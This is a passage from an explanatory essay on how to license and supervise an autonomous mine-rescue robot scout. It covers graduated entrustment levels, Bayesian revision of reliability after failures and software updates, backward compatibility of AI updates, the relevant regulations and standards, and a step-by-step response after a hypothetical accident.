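Licensing is still worthwhile. The engineer David Short told the Royal Academy of Engineering that observers can find it difficult or impossible to predict how another driver will react, yet training gives society confidence that most drivers will use good judgement. A machine doesn't have to be fully explicable to be licensed either, but it needs to be tested on more than a human driver is, and its licence should cover less.

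### Permission for one task at a time

Hospitals extend permission in small steps. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, divides a doctor's work into "entrustable professional activities", tasks a senior doctor can hand over to a trainee. In *Nuts and Bolts of Entrustable Professional Activities* (2013), he describes the decision as a choice of how much supervision the trainee needs. On his scale, a trainee at level 1 may be present but may not do the task. Level 2 requires direct supervision, and level 3 requires indirect supervision. At level 4 the trainee works unsupervised, with distant oversight, and at level 5 she may supervise juniors. The same trainee can be at level 4 for one task and level 2 for another.

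*Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities*, which concerns radiation technologists in Taiwan, divides level 3 by whether the supervisor checks every item, only the key items, or key items only when needed. *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation* shows what else to write down, including the task's limits, the risks if the trainee fails, the sources of evidence and an expiry date. *Entrustment as Assessment* recommends basing high-stakes decisions on several sources of evidence, such as short observations, feedback from several people and tests of skill.

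Some educators now apply entrustment to AI. Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, propose a special scale for tools that do jobs such as screening applications to medical school, and would judge each tool's ability, integrity and benevolence. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* warns that a model may pass examination questions and still fail when faced with local protocols or incomplete information. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) objects to treating more autonomy as the natural next step once a model performs acceptably. It would keep even a well-proven system supervised and limited to clearly defined uses. These proposals concern software in clinics and classrooms, and none tests whether entrustment levels prevent accidents with robots.

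For the scout, level 2 could mean that a person watches it throughout and can stop it. At level 3 it would work alone and people would check its results, and at level 4 the crew would act on its results without checking them. Level 5, where one scout would teach another, has no obvious use because developers can copy a policy between scouts.

| Task | Evidence required | Supervision | What ends the permission |
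|---|---|---|---|
| Measure gas in an empty gallery | Readings that match a reference instrument in smoke, heat and damp | Level 4: the crew acts on the readings, and the command post watches them | An overdue calibration, or a conflict with a rescuer's own meter |
| Mark loose slabs | A pass on unfamiliar ceiling panels, in clear air and in smoke | Level 3: a rescuer sounds every stretch before others walk under it | A missed slab of a kind it used to find, or a software update |
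| Walk among rescuers | Trials with dummies and then with people, and a crew that can predict its turns | Level 2: somebody outside its reach holds a stop control | Contact with a person, an unexpected turn toward one, or a change of crew |
| Lead the way out through smoke | Staged evacuations in which the crew also rejects wrong directions | Level 2: a rescuer checks each turn against a map | One wrong turn |
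| Cross standing water | A depth sensor, and trials over a flooded pit | Level 1: no permission yet | Does not apply |

Widening a permission means moving one task up one step. Having rescuers sound only key stretches of roof with a hammer would save the crew a lot of time, but they would miss more loose slabs elsewhere. If a rescuer finds nine in ten of the loose slabs that the scout misses, ten times as many go undetected where nobody sounds the roof.

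Close supervision also puts a rescuer within the scout's reach, whereas a senior doctor can stand beside a trainee to protect the patient without being in danger herself. Technology and Society puts the lag between seeing a problem and acting on it at about half a second, even for someone paying full attention. At 1.5 metres per second, the scout would walk 75 centimetres before the rescuer pressed the button, and further before it came to a halt. The person with the stop control should therefore watch from a distance, by camera if necessary.

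Supervisors also judge trainees' character, which in *AAPM WGEPA Report 437*, written for medical physicists, includes whether a trainee presents results honestly, admits mistakes and knows when to seek help. The scout can't admit mistakes, but a complete log that the developer can't edit can partly serve the same purpose. The scout's self-assessments can prompt it to request help, but only for difficulties that its model can represent or its checks can detect.

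### Revising the estimate

The counts used to set the length of a test show how often a bad scout would pass. To revise a permission, the assessor needs the probability that this particular scout is good enough, and calculating it requires a starting assumption. One simple choice is a uniform prior, which treats every reliability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely before testing. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the probability of each possible reliability *R* is then proportional to

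*R*ˢ(1 − *R*)ᶠ.

After 22 clean runs, the probability that *R* exceeds 90 percent is 1 − 0.9²³, or 91 percent. If the next run fails, it drops to

1 − 0.9²⁴ − 24 × 0.1 × 0.9²³ ≈ 71 percent.

A software update weakens the old evidence because it came from a slightly different machine. If the assessor halves the weight of each old run, the 22 runs count as 11 and the probability is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72 percent.

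| Evidence so far | Probability that reliability exceeds 90 percent |
|---|---|
| None | 10 percent |
| 22 clean runs | 91 percent |
| 22 clean runs, then a failure | 71 percent |
| 22 clean runs, then an update | 72 percent |
| 22 clean runs, then an update, then a failure | 38 percent |

The failure and the update lower the figure by almost the same amount, but they call for different responses. The failure is evidence that the scout is worse than it seemed, so somebody should look for the cause. The update lowers the figure because the assessor knows less about the updated scout, which may be better than before. Returning the figure to 91 percent takes 11 clean runs after the update and 15 after the failure.

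Giving the old runs half weight is a judgement. If engineers can show that an update changed only how the scout parks at its charger, the old runs might keep nearly all their weight. If the developer replaced the whole policy, the old runs might get no weight, and the figure would return to 10 percent. The assessor should choose the weight before seeing the new results and write down the reason.

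Ordinary shifts can add evidence too, but only where somebody checked whether the machine was right. If the scout reported 50 stretches of roof as sound and nothing fell, it may have been right, or loose slabs may have stayed up by luck. The calculation also treats all failures alike, so the assessor needs a separate limit for failures that can kill.

### An update that makes the team worse

An update can make the scout more reliable overall and still endanger the crew. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI system is 95 percent accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 percent accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. She doesn't know this, so she goes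 on trusting its predictions for them.

To test the effect, Bansal and colleagues hired people online to play a game in which they judged whether objects were defective, with a recommendation each time from an AI called Marvin. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the correct answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time, so accepting every recommendation also earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). Players could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

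Halfway through each 150-round game, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 percent. For some players, its errors stayed within the old pattern, so it might now fail only on small blue squares, and these players did better than before. For others, the update introduced errors on objects Marvin used to get right, and they did worse than players who got no update. They had to learn the new pattern by losing money, but their results later stabilized.

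The payments show why a small improvement can do so much damage. Somebody who knew the old pattern perfectly earned an average of 3.2 cents per object. If the new version made all its errors on objects where she trusted its advice, and she didn't adapt, she would accept correct advice on 65 percent of objects and wrong advice on 15 percent. Her average would fall to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents.

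The game was artificial and nobody could get hurt, but a crew could easily run into the same problem. Suppose the old scout found all 80 loose slabs in clear air and none of the 20 in dust, so the crew always sounded the roof by hand in dust and found those 20 itself. The new scout finds 76 of the 80 in clear air and 18 of the 20 in dust, which raises its total from 80 to 94. But if the crew keeps its old habits, it now walks under four loose slabs that the old scout would have reported.

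Bansal and colleagues measure this danger with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained one version of a predictor on 200 examples and another on 5,000. For one kind of model that predicted deaths in hospital, the larger training set improved performance, but the score was only 40 percent. Ordinary training didn't preserve the old successes because nothing in its objective rewarded doing so. They therefore added a penalty:

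new loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × loss on cases the old version got right.

A larger *λ* makes the new version keep more of the old version's successes. The researchers could often gain much compatibility while losing little accuracy, but very high compatibility meant losing more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapted the penalty to each user's experience. Picking the best variant for each user improved the trade-off by about 13 percent on average, though the benefit varied widely.

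An assessor can calculate the score by replaying old recordings. If the old scout judged 900 of 1,000 panels correctly and the new one judges 940 correctly, including 860 of those 900, the score is 860/900, or 96 percent. The new version has corrected 80 errors and made 40 new ones. The crew needs to see those 40 before it works with the updated scout. If they have something in common, such as wet rock, a rescuer can learn to sound the roof there. If they don't, the crew can't adjust, and the assessor may have to require checks on every stretch of roof again or refuse the update.

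### What laws and standards require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), due to apply from 20 January 2027, covers machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operates with some autonomy. The maker must assess the hazards it can foresee from the way it intends that behaviour to evolve. The control system must not let the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Software that performs safety functions must record its safety-related decisions, and the maker must keep the records for a year.

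Of these, the limit on movement helps most with surprises, because it can hold even when nobody foresaw what the machine would do inside it. The regulation also requires makers to reduce the risk of contact with people nearby and the mental stress of working with the machine. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand. The scout's slip estimates change after release, so they seem to count as self-evolving. A learned policy that the developer has frozen may not count, although it can surprise people just as badly.

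Mining standards rely more on keeping people and machines apart. The 2019 edition of ISO 17757, the international standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, sets safety requirements for the machines and for the systems and infrastructure around them. Much of the protection comes from controlling who may enter the area where the machines run. This protects people even when a machine behaves in a way nobody predicted, as long as the barrier holds, and it suits driverless haul trucks. But a rescue scout is useful only if people follow it in, so a mine can't protect its crew by separation alone.

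The US defence department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic testing before the military fields an autonomous weapon, and more testing after changes, including those that result from machine learning. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the limits of time and place that its commanders intend, it must end the engagement or seek an operator's input. The directive governs the use of force and sets no limit on how close an unarmed robot scout may walk to an army's own soldiers. IDA's licensing scheme is a research proposal and has no legal force.

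Cutting the power, which older safety rules often treat as the safe response, may cause a legged robot that has to balance to fall on somebody. An ISO working group has been drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, including humanoids. Until such a standard is final, the assessor and developer have to define a safe stop for the scout themselves, such as crouching before switching off its motors.

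These rules leave most decisions about the scout to the assessor. For example, none of them specifies a success rate for roof inspection or a number of clean runs after an update.

### After a surprise

Suppose that, two shifts after an update, the scout backs up in a narrow passage without sounding its horn and pins a rescuer's leg against the wall.

Any crew member should be able to stop the scout without giving a reason, but only the assessor can restore its permission. The crew frees the rescuer and moves out of reach. If the scout is blocking the way out, somebody drives it clear by remote control. The assessor then suspends permission to walk among people for every scout with the same software.

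Before anyone restarts the scout or installs a repair, a technician copies its sensor recordings, commands, software version and slip estimates. A restart could overwrite data needed to explain the movement. The rescuers write down where they stood and what they expected, which the sensors can't record.

Other crews need a warning the same day, even if nobody knows the cause yet. "The scout may reverse without a horn, so stay three metres behind it" gives them enough to act on until there is an explanation.

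Engineers replay the recording to find the cause. In the replay, the scout backs up again, and they find dust on its rear camera. When they remove the dust from the images, the horn sounds. The horn sounds only for people, and the updated software had mistaken a dusty view of a person for rock. If the replay hadn't reproduced the movement, the fault might have been in the motors, the timing or something the log didn't record. The crew would then have needed a precaution that works whatever the cause, such as a rule that nobody walks behind the scout.

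Retesting takes far fewer passes when the assessor knows what causes the fault. If the scout reversed silently once in every 50 passes, an unrepaired scout would complete 22 clean passes 64 percent of the time. The assessor would need 149 clean passes to show with 95 percent confidence that the fault had become rarer than that. But with dust on the camera, the fault might appear in four passes out of five, and an unrepaired scout would then complete three clean passes less than 1 percent of the time. The assessor should also vary the dust, the lighting and the rescuers' clothing, in case the repair works only for the recorded accident, and repeat the old tests in case the repair has broken something else.

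The scout regains permission in stages. It first works in an empty gallery, then walks past dummies, and then walks past people who know about the fault and have room to step aside. Each stage ends when the evidence is good enough, however long that takes. The crew also repeats the prediction test with new recordings of the repaired scout reversing. The scout walks in a narrow passage with rescuers again, at level 2, only after these stages and the test are complete.

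Most surprises are milder, and if the assessor suspended the scout for each of them, the crew would learn to stop reporting them. The assessor can judge each one by asking what would have happened if a person had stood in the worst place. A halt at a puddle in a wide gallery needs only an entry in the log and a word to the next shift. If the scout halts in the crew's only way out, the assessor should suspend its permission to enter such passages until somebody knows why it stopped.
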